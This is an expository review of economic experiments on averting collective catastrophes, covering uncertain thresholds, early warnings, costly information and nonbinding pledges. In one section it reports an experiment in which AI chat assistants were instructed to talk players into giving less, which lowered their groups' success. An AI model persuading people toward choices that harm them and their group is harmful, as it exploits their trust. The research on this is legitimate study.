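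Dannenberg and colleagues interpret this as evidence that early contributions encourage others to contribute because, unlike proposals, they cost money. In support of that view, 40 percent of players facing ambiguity said they had given less than planned because the others gave little, compared with 3 percent of those who knew the threshold. But generous people probably give more in every round, so a group with several of them would show the same correlation even if nobody influenced anyone else. An experiment would have to vary the first contributions independently to separate the two explanations.

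### The same risk in different words

When a threshold becomes uncertain, players lose both a strong incentive to reach an exact total and a number to aim for. Brown and Kroll (2017) tried to separate these effects in *Avoiding an uncertain catastrophe*. They had 378 students in Colorado play the ten-round game in groups of six, without communicating. Each group played the game three times and was paid for one of them, picked at random.

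In groups with equal wealth, everyone had $40. In the unequal groups, three players had $50 and three had $30. Brown and Kroll described the danger in three ways:

| What the players knew | Games in which equal groups reached $120 | Games in which unequal groups reached $120 | Average contribution, equal and unequal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120; a 50% risk of losing everything if they miss it | 18 of 30 | 21 of 30 | $113 and $116 |
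| Threshold of $120; the risk falls steadily from 100% at $0 to zero at $120 | 9 of 36 | 18 of 33 | $110 and $116 |
| Threshold equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $120; certain loss if they miss it | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | $94 and $97 |

The $94 comes from the main text, while a chart caption gives $88 for the same treatment.

The second and third descriptions differ only in wording. Under both, a group that gives $90 has a 25 percent chance of losing everything. The group does best to give $120 in total, but a selfish player would not give an equal share. If the other five players give $20 each, the sixth can expect to keep $33.33 on average by giving nothing and $20 by also giving $20. When all six are selfish, they give about $6 each, or $36 in total.

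In groups with equal wealth, weakening the incentive to reach exactly $120 lowered the average contribution by only $3. Removing the number from the description lowered it by another $16, although the payoffs stayed the same. A visible target therefore seems to raise contributions even when reaching it exactly has no special reward. This complicates Barrett and Dannenberg's explanation, which relies only on incentives.

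Incentives could still matter despite this result, because the first description is a weak benchmark. Under the first description, as in the 2008 game, a group facing a 50 percent risk earns no more on average by reaching the target than by giving nothing. Under the second, a group that gives nothing is certain to lose everything. This greater danger may have made up for the weaker incentive to reach the exact total.

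Neither contributions nor success rates changed significantly over the three games. But low contributions in the first game had different effects depending on how the risk was described. Three groups facing the 50 percent risk gave only about $80 at first. Two of them later fell to about $36, while the third rose to $118. Groups given the other two descriptions tended to stay near their initial level. Brown and Kroll suggest that these groups were steadier because every dollar reduced their risk, whereas a group facing the 50 percent risk gained nothing unless it reached the threshold.

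Unequal wealth did no visible harm either. Equal and unequal groups gave almost the same amount when the threshold was uncertain. Unequal groups did better under the second description, but Brown and Kroll have no good explanation for this and suspect it is an anomaly.

### How much does uncertainty hurt?

In all three experiments with an uncertain threshold, players gave less than those who knew it but more than selfish players would have given. The consequences were very different, partly because the possible thresholds covered different ranges:

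| Experiment | Range of the uncertain threshold | Best total for the group | Total from selfish players | Average given | Chance of averting the catastrophe with that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg | 100–200 chips | 200 | 0 | 77 | 0% |
| Dannenberg and colleagues, known odds | €0–240 | €100 | €0–40 | €101 | 46% |
| Brown and Kroll, equal wealth | $0–120 | $120 | $36 | $94 | 78% |

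In the chip game, the first 100 chips did nothing to prevent the catastrophe, and the group could buy only 100 chips at the low price. In the other two experiments, even small contributions gave some protection. A moderate shortfall therefore made catastrophe certain in the chip game but only more likely in the others.

Brown and Kroll's range also made the task easier, because the average threshold fell from $120 to $60. Groups with equal wealth that knew the threshold reached it in 60 percent of games and had an even chance of escaping the loss in the rest, so their overall chance of avoiding the loss was 80 percent. Uncertainty about the threshold lowered contributions, but the overall chance was still about 78 percent.

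Brown and Kroll point out that uncertainty lowered contributions by $19 in their first game, nearly the same as the €20 drop in the experiment of Dannenberg and colleagues. The similarity is less informative than it looks, because Brown and Kroll treat the two ranges of possible thresholds as the same when the one used by Dannenberg and colleagues extended to €240. As a result, uncertainty lowered the best total contribution for the group from €120 to €100 in that experiment but left it at $120 in Brown and Kroll's.

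The range is only one possible reason for the different results. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups had ten members instead of six, and each player made a single decision without seeing what the others gave. In the ten-round games, players could start with small amounts and continue if the others did the same. None of the three experiments varied these features separately, so they cannot show how much each contributed to the collapse.

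Barrett and Dannenberg's version best fits a danger that cheap measures alone cannot avert. They compare their range of 100 to 200 chips to Rockström and co-authors' estimate that a critical threshold for the polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The concentration was already about 400 when Barrett and Dannenberg wrote their 2014 paper. Returning to 350 would require removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, a more expensive technology that the €1 chips represent.

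## How much must the uncertainty shrink before groups cooperate?

Groups can avert a catastrophe without knowing the exact threshold, but the range of possible values has to be narrow. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how narrow it must be in their chip game and then tested the prediction. Groups did well when the range was 10 chips wide. When it was 20 chips wide, no group gave enough to have any chance of success.

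### The dividing line

An expensive chip costs €1, returns €0.05 to each player and can make the €15 loss less likely. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, each chip inside that range lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1/*W* and saves each player €15/*W* on average. This saving is only €0.15 in the 100–200 game, but €1.50 if the range is 10 chips wide.

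A selfish player is therefore willing to give an expensive chip if

15/*W* + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which is true as long as *W* is no more than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg use the same condition. For a loss *X*, a chip price *c*, a direct benefit *b* and a range of width *W*, they require *X* to be at least (*c* − *b*) × *W*. The widest range that meets this condition is *X*/(*c* − *b*), which they call the dividing line. If the range is narrower, the players are in a coordination game, and contributing enough to reach the top of the range is a Nash equilibrium. If the range is wider, the only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing.

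A small change in the width of the threshold range can reverse a player's incentives. Suppose a group is about to reach the top of the range, and one player whose share is 16 chips considers giving only the ten cheap ones. This saves €6 and forgoes €0.30 in returns. If the range is 145–155, it also creates a 60 percent chance of losing €15, so the player loses €3.30 on average. If the range is 140–160, the chance is only 30 percent, so on average the player gains €1.20 and each of the other nine loses €4.80.

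The condition is incomplete because it covers only one chip at a time. When players know the threshold, *W* is zero and even a tiny loss satisfies the condition. But the loss must also outweigh the €5.25 that a player in that game can gain by giving nothing. The €15 loss in the experiment passes this second test, both for a known threshold and for the 145–155 range.

Barrett and Dannenberg varied only the width of the range, but a larger loss from catastrophe or a lower price for the expensive chips could also satisfy the condition. With a range of 100–200, players would be in a coordination game if the catastrophe cost each of them €95, or if an expensive chip cost no more than €0.20.

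### What happened on each side of the line

The study compared five treatments, each with ten groups of ten students in Magdeburg. Data for two of them, the known threshold and the widest range, came from the same researchers' 2012 experiment, and 300 new players took part in the other three. The average threshold was 150 chips in every treatment, and the other rules stayed the same.

| | 150 | 145–155 | 140–160 | 135–165 | 100–200 |
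|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the range | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Value to the giver of an expensive chip inside the range | – | €1.55 | €0.80 | €0.55 | €0.20 |
| Best total for the group | 150 | 155 | 160 | 165 | 200 |
| Average group contribution | 150.9 | 153.5 | 117.4 | 112.9 | 77.2 |
| Lowest and highest group contribution | 136–159 | 148–160 | 80–139 | 68–130 | 55–107 |
| Players who gave at least what they pledged | 98% | 80% | 55% | 46% | 18% |
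| Groups certain to avert the catastrophe | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Groups with some chance of averting it | – | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The six uncertain groups in the 145–155 treatment had chances of between 30 and 80 percent.

Contributions dropped sharply when the threshold range widened from 145–155 chips to 140–160. Every group facing the narrower range gave more than any group facing the wider one, and the average contribution fell by 36 chips. Widening the range further, from 20 chips to 30, lowered the average by fewer than five more. The sharp drop therefore occurs at a width between 10 and 20 chips, as the theory predicts, although the experiment cannot confirm the exact figure of 15.8.

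Difficulty in agreeing on a target does not explain the drop. With a range of 140–160, ten equal shares of 16 chips add up to the safe total of 160. In these groups, 69 percent of players proposed that total and 64 percent pledged 16 chips, but only 33 percent gave 16. With a range of 145–155, the equal share would be 15.5 chips, which nobody could give, yet these groups came close to the safe total. Brown and Kroll found that a visible number can raise contributions, but here an obvious number had little effect when players gained by giving less.

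The theory predicts contributions less well beyond the dividing line. It predicts zero for all three wide ranges, but the groups gave between 77 and 117 chips on average, and they gave less as the range widened. The share of players who gave either nothing or exactly ten chips rose from 38 percent at 140–160 to 44 percent at 135–165 and 66 percent at 100–200. One likely reason is that cheating became more profitable. A player who gave only cheap chips would gain €1.20 when the range was 140–160 and €8 when it was 100–200.

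Players' answers after the game also changed at the dividing line. When the range was 145–155, 47 percent said they had trusted the others "very much" to keep their pledges, compared with 27 percent at 140–160 and 10 percent at 100–200. The share who felt strongly betrayed rose from 14 percent at 145–155 to 30 percent at 140–160, then fell to 16 percent at 100–200. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest it fell because players facing the widest range had not expected a better outcome.

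Even when the uncertainty was small enough to favor cooperation, it made groups more fragile. When players knew the threshold and their pledges fell short of it, they tended to give more than they had pledged. When they knew only that the threshold was between 145 and 155, some responded to low pledges by giving more, but others gave less.

The sharp break may not appear in every threshold game. Barrett and Dannenberg reviewed earlier experiments and found that moderate increases in uncertainty had no significant effect on contributions and that only very large increases lowered them. Those games typically had five players who could not communicate and each played with several different ranges. The payoffs also differed, so any dividing lines in those games would lie elsewhere.

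### Early warnings

Climate scientists hope to narrow the range of possible thresholds by detecting early-warning signals, such as statistical signs that a system is becoming less resilient. Players in the 2014 experiment knew the final range from the start, whereas countries would get a warning only after years of facing a much wider range, during which they may have cooperated too little to catch up.

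Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, recreated this situation with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played the ten-round game with $40 each, and groups that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Players made nonbinding proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6.

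Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other 30 initially knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Just before round 6, ten of these groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and another ten learned that it lay between $108 and $132. The last ten received no new information.

| | Known threshold | No warning | Wide warning ($84–156) | Narrow warning ($108–132) |
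|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average group contribution | $119 | $101 | $109 | $124 |
| Groups that gave at least $120 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average chance of averting the catastrophe | 90% | 42% | 38% | 61% |

With the narrow warning, contributions jumped in round 6, and groups gave significantly more in the second half of the game than groups without a warning (*p* = 0.002). The wide warning had no significant effect. The narrow warning also seemed to improve the chance of averting the catastrophe, from 42 to 61 percent, but with ten groups per treatment the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16).

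These chances understate how useful the narrow warning was, because it also ruled out the low thresholds that a group might have reached by luck. The $101 that groups gave without a warning had a 42 percent chance of being enough when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. The same amount would have had a 24 percent chance after the wide warning and no chance after the narrow one. Groups that received the narrow warning gave more, which they needed to do to have any chance of reaching the threshold.

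Only two of the ten groups given the narrow range reached $132, the total that guaranteed safety. If each player had given $22, the group would have reached it and everyone would have kept $18 for certain. If each gave $20, they would keep only $11 on average. Self-interest may explain why most groups stopped short. In Hurlstone and colleagues' theoretical model, selfish players facing the narrow range give about $125 in total, because the last few dollars protect the group but cost the giver more than they return. The real groups gave almost exactly that amount. The model also predicts $99 after the wide warning, when groups actually gave $109. Without a warning, it predicts only $11, but groups gave $101.

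Narrower ranges helped in both Barrett and Dannenberg's 2014 experiment and Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, but the results do not give a common figure for how precise a warning must be. Hurlstone and colleagues see their results as confirming the 2014 experiment, because in both cases a warning "within 10%" of the threshold worked and one within 30 percent did not. However, the percentages measure different things. Hurlstone and colleagues' narrow range extends 10 percent either side of $120, while Barrett and Dannenberg's successful range of 145–155 extends only about 3 percent either side of 150. Barrett and Dannenberg's 135–165 range, which does extend 10 percent either side, failed completely. There is no reason to expect a common figure, because the dividing line depends on the loss and the cost of contributing.

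The experiment also cannot show how early a warning has to come, because every warning arrived just before round 6. Groups still had plenty of time then, since six players giving the maximum of $4 a round could add $120 in the remaining five rounds. Groups in all four treatments had also given similar amounts up to that point. After a warning just before round 9, a group could have added only $48 more, so it would already have needed $84 to reach $132. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the surest way to locate a real threshold may be to get closer to it, when it could be too late to stop.

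Both warnings also kept the average threshold at $120. A warning that the threshold was higher than expected might have led players to contribute more or to give up.

### Paying to find out

In the experiments described so far, players received information about the threshold for free. Stangenberg and Xu (2025), in *You Know, So I Know!*, let players buy it in a two-player game with no catastrophe. Each player had 10 tokens and could give 0, 5 or 10. The threshold was equally likely to be 10 or 20 tokens. If the pair reached it, each player received a bonus of 15 tokens. If not, they lost whatever they had given.

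A selfish player without further information never gives 10, because keeping the tokens earns more on average whatever the other player does. Selfish pairs can therefore succeed at most half the time, when both give 5 and the threshold is low. In some treatments, players could pay a small fee for a private signal that correctly identified the threshold 90 percent of the time. If both buy one, each can give 5 after a low signal and 10 after a high one. They then always reach the low threshold and reach the high threshold 81 percent of the time, when both signals are correct, so they succeed in 90.5 percent of games overall.

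Real pairs did much worse than this, but the signals still helped. Without signals, 27 percent of pairs reached the threshold. This rose to 39 percent when players could buy a signal in secret and to 50 percent when each could see whether the other had bought one. Players never saw what the other's signal indicated, but knowing that a partner had bought one made a high contribution less risky, because two correct signals would point to the same action.

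When both players had bought signals, they succeeded in 69 percent of games if the purchases were visible and 54 percent if they were secret. This comparison is less reliable than the one between whole treatments, because players chose whether to buy and the more cooperative ones may have bought more often. The share of players who bought a signal did not differ significantly between visible purchases (71 percent) and secret ones (63 percent).

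Buying information does not always help. Stangenberg and Xu cite an experiment by Deb and co-authors in which groups of four could pay to learn about the threshold in a game with a catastrophe. The option to buy information had negative effects, partly because players did not adjust their beliefs enough to what they learned. This game is closer to the collective-risk experiments than the two-player game is, so the benefit seen with two players may not carry over to larger groups trying to avert a loss.

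### A simulation of costly information

The price of information may also matter. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model and computer simulations rather than an experiment with people.

In the simulation, a population of 100 players forms random groups of eight. Contributing costs a player 10 percent of their money. The threshold is the number of contributors a group needs, from zero to eight, and if too few contribute, every member loses everything with probability *r*. Each player follows one of four rules: always contribute, never contribute, pay to see the exact threshold and contribute only if it is at least four, or pay to see it and contribute only if it is below four. Over time, players tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally they switch rules at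 random.

In the model, a contribution changes the outcome only if the group is exactly one contributor short. If the probability of that is *P*, contributing changes a player's expected earnings by *r* × *P* − 0.10, as a share of his or her starting money, where *r* is the risk of catastrophe if the group misses the threshold and 0.10 is the cost of contributing. At an 80 percent risk, contributing raises expected earnings only if *P* is above 12.5 percent.

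Knowing the threshold is useful only if it changes what a player does. Someone who would otherwise always contribute can avoid contributing in vain, which saves at most 0.10 each time. Someone who would otherwise never contribute can contribute only when the gain exceeds the cost. But if never contributing is better than always contributing, the average gain from those cases must be smaller than the average waste in the others, which is again at most 0.10. Knowing the threshold is therefore never worth more to a player than the cost of contributing, and usually worth less.

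When information cost 0.01 in the simulation, about 30 to 50 percent of players bought it, depending on which thresholds were most likely. Groups with the option to buy it succeeded more often than groups without the option at almost every level of risk. When information cost 0.10, as much as contributing, few players bought it, and groups with the option succeeded less often than groups without it.

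These results depend on how the simulated players use what they learn. The players compare the threshold with a fixed value of four and ignore whether their own contribution is likely to be decisive. As a result, they earn less than they would with the better of the two unconditional rules, even before paying for the information. People might use the information better or worse than this, and the players in the study by Deb and co-authors seem to have used it worse.

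Fernández Domingos and colleagues also let buyers share what they learned with their group. One buyer could then guide several others, and groups began to cooperate at lower risk. But sharing also tempted players to wait for someone else to pay. At low risk, buyers earned less than the players who relied on them, but at higher risk they earned more, because those who waited sometimes ended up in groups where nobody had bought the information.

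Shared information can also be false. In one simulation on a network where high thresholds were likely, groups succeeded 81 percent of the time. Adding 20 players who never contributed and told their neighbours that the threshold was zero cut this to 12 percent. Adding 20 who never contributed but stayed silent cut it only to 41 percent, so the false reports accounted for much of the drop. Success recovered after the false sources disappeared, but recovery took thousands of rounds of imitation.

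## Do nonbinding pledges raise contributions?

Nonbinding pledges probably help groups reach a known threshold, but they rarely raise average contributions in games without one. Free conversation raises cooperation more reliably than exchanging numerical pledges.

Barrett and Dannenberg let all their groups exchange proposals and pledges, so their experiments cannot show how pledging affected contributions. Measuring that effect requires a comparison with groups that play the same game without pledging.

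### What a pledge can do

A pledge can help players agree on who gives what, reassure players who will give only if others do, or mislead others into giving more. How much each matters depends on the game.

Agreement matters most when players know the threshold, because many ways of dividing the cost are then equilibria. Players can use pledges to check whether their planned contributions reach the threshold before anyone pays. Without a threshold, they have no fixed total to divide.

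Reassurance can also help when there is a known threshold, because even a selfish player wastes money by contributing when the others hold back. Without a threshold, it can work only on conditional cooperators who believe the pledges. Bochet and Putterman (2004), in *Not Just Babble*, argue that players might believe pledges if they think some players dislike lying or reciprocate cooperation. If everyone knew that all players cared only about money, pledges would be meaningless.

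Misleading others is most tempting when there is no threshold. Bochet and Putterman used the standard four-player game, but gave each player 10 experimental dollars instead of 20 tokens. If everyone pledges 10 and the other three keep their pledges, a player earns 22 by giving nothing, compared with 16 by giving 10.

When players know the threshold, a false pledge can hurt the player who makes it by causing the group to miss the threshold. Uncertainty about the threshold makes lying profitable, which is consistent with the wide gap between pledges and contributions in Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment.

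### Pledges with a known threshold

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested pledges with 240 students in Magdeburg. They used the ten-round game from 2008, with its threshold of €120 and a 50 percent risk of catastrophe.

The computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In half the groups, each player paid €2 per round. In the other half, three "poor" players paid €4 per round and three "rich" players paid nothing, so the poor had €28 left and the rich still had €40. Either way, the group had collected €36 and needed another €84.

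Players could pledge in half of the equal groups and half of the unequal ones. After round 3, each player announced how much they would give over the next seven rounds, and the screen showed whether the group's plans added up to €120. After round 7, they made new pledges for the last three rounds.

| Treatment | Groups that reached €120 | Average total in groups that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players, no pledges | 5 of 10 | €70 |
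| Equal players, pledges | 7 of 10 | €63 |
| Unequal players, no pledges | 2 of 10 | €96 |
| Unequal players, pledges | 6 of 10 | €88 |

Overall, 13 of the 20 groups with pledges succeeded, compared with seven of the 20 without. If pledges had no effect, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in nine (Fisher's exact test). These results suggest, but don't establish, that pledges help.

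*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) later listed Tavoni and colleagues' study among those in which pledges did not affect average contributions, referring to the groups with equal players. The study found no statistically significant effect in those groups, but its estimate is too imprecise to show that pledges do nothing. Tavoni and colleagues estimate that pledges raised the chance of success among equals by about 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 22, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 64.

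The estimate for average contributions is just as imprecise. Pledges raised an equal player's contribution by an estimated €1.11, with a standard error of €1.21. The regression also controls for motives players reported afterwards, such as having given up on the target. If pledges kept players from giving up, the estimate would leave out that part of their effect.

Average contributions are also a poor measure of success in a threshold game. Groups with unequal players gave an average of about €100 without pledges and €107 with them, but three times as many succeeded with pledges. The successful groups gave about €120. In the regression, pledges raised the success rate of these groups by an estimated 40 percentage points, which is significant at the 5 percent level. Fisher's exact test on the 20 groups gives weaker evidence, with a two-sided *p*-value of 0.17.

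### How pledges may have helped

The unequal groups also had to agree on how rich and poor players would split the remaining €84. If all six players gave another €14, the rich would finish with €26 and the poor with €14. The poor could also expect €14 if nobody gave anything more, so an equal split would gain them nothing on average. If each rich player gave €20 and each poor player €8, the group would still collect €84 and everyone would finish with €20.

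Successful groups came close to that arrangement. Over the whole game, including the first three rounds, their rich and poor players each contributed about €20. In failed groups, the rich contributed €12.83 each and the poor €18.17. Players also disagreed about what was fair. Ninety percent of the poor thought the rich should pay more in the remaining rounds, but only 62 percent of the rich did.

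Pledges may have helped players in unequal groups more because a fair division was less obvious to them. But the estimated effects, 40 points for unequal groups and 20 for equal ones, are too imprecise to show that the true effects differ.

The timing also suggests that pledges helped players coordinate. Contributions in round 4, just after the first pledges, were similar in all four treatments, so pledging did not make players start more generously. But in equal groups with pledges, players made 71 percent more €4 contributions in rounds 8 to 10 than in rounds 5 to 7. In unequal groups without pledges, they made 21 percent fewer and contributed nothing 32 percent more often. Players in the pledge treatments had exchanged new pledges after round 7, so they knew how much more their group needed and who planned to contribute it.

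Players mostly kept their word. In the last three rounds, groups with unequal players pledged an average of €32.60 and gave €31.80, while groups with equal players pledged €29.60 and gave €30. But keeping pledges is not enough if they are too low. The unequal groups first pledged an average of €71, well below the €84 they needed, and went on to give €72.

Tavoni and colleagues also found that groups were less likely to succeed when players departed from their pledges. When the gap between pledges and contributions over the last seven rounds was €10 wider, the chance of success was about 40 percentage points lower. Broken pledges may have caused some of these failures, but players also had good reason to break a pledge once their group could no longer reach the threshold.

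Given the payoffs, players had little reason to lie, but a player could take advantage of the group by openly making a low pledge. Suppose that all six players in an equal group pledge €14, and one of them gives nothing. The group stops at €106, short of the threshold, and the liar can expect to finish with €17 instead of a certain €20. If one player instead pledges and gives only €4, the other five can still reach the threshold by giving €16 each. They would each finish with €18, slightly more than the €17 they could expect if everyone stopped giving, and the player who pledged €4 would keep €30.

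The three fixed rounds may have reduced the effect of pledges by helping groups succeed without them. Half of the equal groups succeeded without pledging, compared with one of ten in the 2008 experiment at the same risk. After the fixed rounds, each 2011 group had already contributed €36, which it would waste by giving up. The rounds may also have made €2 per round seem like the normal contribution.

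A nonbinding agreement does not necessarily raise contributions in a threshold game, even if it is more formal than a pledge. Del Ponte and colleagues describe a game by Feige and co-authors (2018) in which each player could propose how much every member of the group should contribute. The group adopted a proposal only if everyone voted for it, and even then nobody had to follow it. This procedure did not raise contributions. It differs from the 2011 pledges in several ways, including giving every player a veto, so comparing the two cannot show which feature mattered.

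### Pledges without a threshold

Without a threshold, average contributions are usually about the same with and without pledges. Bochet and Putterman studied this with groups of four Brown University students, who played ten rounds with 10 experimental dollars per round. In 11 groups, each player could type in a possible contribution before each round, see the others' numbers and revise their own for up to 90 seconds. Another 12 groups played without this step.

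Average contributions did not differ significantly between the two treatments, and they declined over time in both. Players tended to move their announcements towards the average of the others', and those who announced more also gave more. Their contributions responded clearly to what the others had given in the previous round, but the response to the others' latest announcements was weaker and not statistically significant.

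Contributions also differed more between groups with announcements than between groups without them. The three most cooperative groups with announcements gave more than the three most cooperative groups without them in nine of the ten rounds. The three least cooperative groups with announcements gave less than their counterparts, also in nine rounds. Bochet and Putterman conclude that announcements helped some groups cooperate and helped dishonest players exploit others, so the effects cancelled out on average. This is plausible, but with so few groups, a few unusually generous or selfish ones could produce the same pattern.

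To test whether dishonesty destroyed trust, the researchers measured how far players' contributions in the first four rounds fell below their announcements. For each extra dollar of shortfall, average contributions in rounds 5 to 9 were 95 cents lower. This calculation also includes groups whose players could punish one another. Dishonesty may have destroyed trust, but the same pattern would appear if selfish players broke their word early and gave little later, without influencing anyone else.

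Other pledge procedures have mostly failed too, according to Del Ponte and colleagues' review:

| Experiment | How players made commitments | Effect on contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Dannenberg (2016) | The experimenters set a common commitment, which took effect if every player joined but did not bind anyone | No increase |
| Cherry and co-authors (2021) | Players announced their own intentions in a two-stage public goods game | No effect on the average |
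| McEvoy and co-authors (2022), reducing damage only | Players chose their own pledges, without negotiating or voting | No increase |
| McEvoy and co-authors (2022), reducing or adapting to damage | The same | A temporary increase |

Pledges helped only in the last row of the table, where players could spend money either on preventing damage for everyone or on protecting themselves from it, and the effect did not last. Dannenberg's result shows that players choosing low pledges for themselves is only part of the problem. In that experiment, the experimenters chose the commitment, and players could join it and still gain by giving less.

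### Why conversation works better

Bochet and Putterman's data on numerical announcements came from a larger experiment that also tested conversation. In that experiment, reported in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (Bochet, Page and Putterman, 2002), eight groups talked face to face for five minutes before the ten rounds began. Players could discuss anything except threats and side payments. Another 12 groups used an anonymous chat room.

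Face-to-face conversation increased contributions so much that letting players punish one another had no significant further effect. Talking in a chat room also increased contributions substantially, but it came close to the effect of face-to-face conversation only when players could also punish one another. Numerical announcements alone had no net effect, although the game and payoffs were the same.

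Reviews of other experiments, including Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis, also find that communication increases cooperation. In 1995, Sally analysed 37 studies of social dilemmas, which included 130 treatments, and found that face-to-face communication had the strongest effect of all the features he examined, including the gain from cooperating and the number of rounds.

Bochet and Putterman suggest several reasons words work better than numbers. Players who understand the dilemma can explain it to the others, propose a joint plan and ask everyone to commit to it. Players can also appeal to fairness, build team spirit and judge how trustworthy the others are. A player who types "10" can do none of this, and the others cannot tell whether the number is a promise, a suggestion or an attempt to get them to give more.

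Bochet and Putterman tested whether adding promises to the numerical game would raise contributions. After the announcements, each player could choose a sentence promising a specific contribution or decline to make a promise. This did not significantly raise contributions unless players could also punish one another. The published version, *Not just babble* (2009), adds that announcements can make punishment more efficient by letting players give free warnings first.

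The test may have underestimated the effect of promises. Players heard in the instructions that the computer would not stop them from giving a different amount than they had promised, and some chuckled or raised their eyebrows. They may have taken this as permission to lie. A promise may also feel more serious when someone makes it in their own words, after others have asked for it, than when they choose a sentence from a menu.

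Another possible reason is that people need to see or hear one another. In an experiment by Brosig, Ockenfels and Weimann, video conferences worked almost as well as meeting in person, while sound alone worked less well. They concluded that facial expressions and body language were important. But conversation can help without either, as it did in the chat room. Players there were anonymous, so fear of embarrassment after the experiment cannot explain the chat room's effect, although it may explain part of the effect of meeting face to face.

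Bochet and colleagues' groups all played without a threshold, so the results do not show how much conversation would add when players already have a common target. The closest evidence from a threshold game comes from *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, in which players could signal their mood and expectations but could not talk freely. The signals helped even in culturally mixed groups.

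### Persuasive messages written by AI

Players might also respond to advice from outside the group. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, tested this with 1,283 people recruited online, who played 307 games in groups of up to five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and could give any number of them. The threshold was six tokens per player. If the group missed it, there was an 80 percent chance that everyone would lose the tokens they had kept in that round.

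In the experiment, a "pledge" was a player's first choice, which the other players never saw. In most treatments, the player then received a message and could change that choice before it counted. Some players read a fixed message encouraging high contributions. Others chatted for at least 30 seconds with an AI assistant instructed to get them to give either more or less. Some assistants also tailored their arguments to the player's answers to a questionnaire about sharing money with others.

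| Treatment | Average number of rounds in which the group reached the threshold | Average contribution in tokens | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 3.75 of 5 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| AI encouraging cooperation | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| AI encouraging cooperation, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| AI encouraging selfishness | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
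| AI encouraging selfishness, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistants raised contributions and success in the first round, but the effect faded afterwards. The selfish assistants had a larger effect that lasted throughout the game. Players who followed the selfish assistants' advice kept more tokens at first but earned less overall, because their groups missed the threshold more often.

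The experiment by Møller and colleagues does not establish their warning that selfish behaviour may be easier to encourage than cooperation, because the two kinds of assistant suggested changes of different sizes. The cooperative ones typically suggested giving one more token, while the selfish ones suggested giving two or three fewer. The success rate also had less room to rise than to fall, since groups without any message already reached the threshold in 75 percent of rounds.

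The payoffs also favoured the selfish advice because tokens above the threshold earned nothing, so a player who expected the group to overshoot could gain by giving less. One participant reasoned that the group had collected 31 tokens in the previous round, one more than it needed, so giving seven instead of eight might still be enough. If two players had each given one token less, the group would have missed the threshold.

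The cooperative assistants could encourage a player to give more, but they could not tell the player what the others were planning. Players learned the group's total after each round and could judge whether the advice was worth following. This may be why the effect faded, though the experiment did not test that explanation. An experiment with assistants that passed on the other players' pledges would more directly test whether AI can help a group coordinate.

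## Does reviewing pledges raise contributions?

Review clearly raises contributions when players can reject one another's pledges before anyone pays and the computer carries out the pledges they accept. When players only grade one another, they set higher targets and pledge more, but their contributions rise little. A rule that pledges may only rise has not helped in games with separate rounds, because players start with lower pledges.

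### Grading one another

Barrett and Dannenberg designed their 2016 experiment to imitate the Paris Agreement. Groups of five played a smaller version of the chip game with an uncertain threshold. Each player had five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and each contributed chip paid every player €0.05. The threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 100 chips, and missing it cost each player €20.

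A group had only 25 cheap chips, so it needed to contribute more than 25 expensive red ones to have any chance of averting the catastrophe. Each chip beyond the fiftieth lowered the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points, a benefit worth €0.45 to the player who gave it and €2.25 to the group. Because a red chip cost €1, the game was again a prisoners' dilemma. Each player finished with €24 if everyone gave everything and €14.50 if nobody gave anything, including a reserve of €19.

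The game had four steps:

1. Each player proposed a total for the group, and the median proposal became the group target.
2. Each player pledged a number of chips.
3. Each player guessed how many chips the others would give on average, and earned €1 if the guess was within one chip of the truth.
4. Players contributed in two stages. After the first, they saw what everyone had given.

Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four treatments, players also graded every member of their group, including themselves, from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), as German schools do. Everyone then saw the average grade each player had received from the others. The grades had no effect on earnings.

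| | No grades | Grades before contributions | Grades between the two stages | Grades after contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Average proposal for the group total | 79 | 92 | 85 | 92 |
| Median group contribution | About 60 | About 60 | About 60 | Above 70 |
| Lowest and highest group contribution | 35–78 | 54–85 | 30–92 | 25–95 |
| Average grade from other players | – | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

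Players proposed significantly higher totals when they graded one another before or after contributing. Pledges also rose in all three treatments with grades, though the evidence is weaker (*p* below 0.10 in each case). In every treatment, however, pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges.

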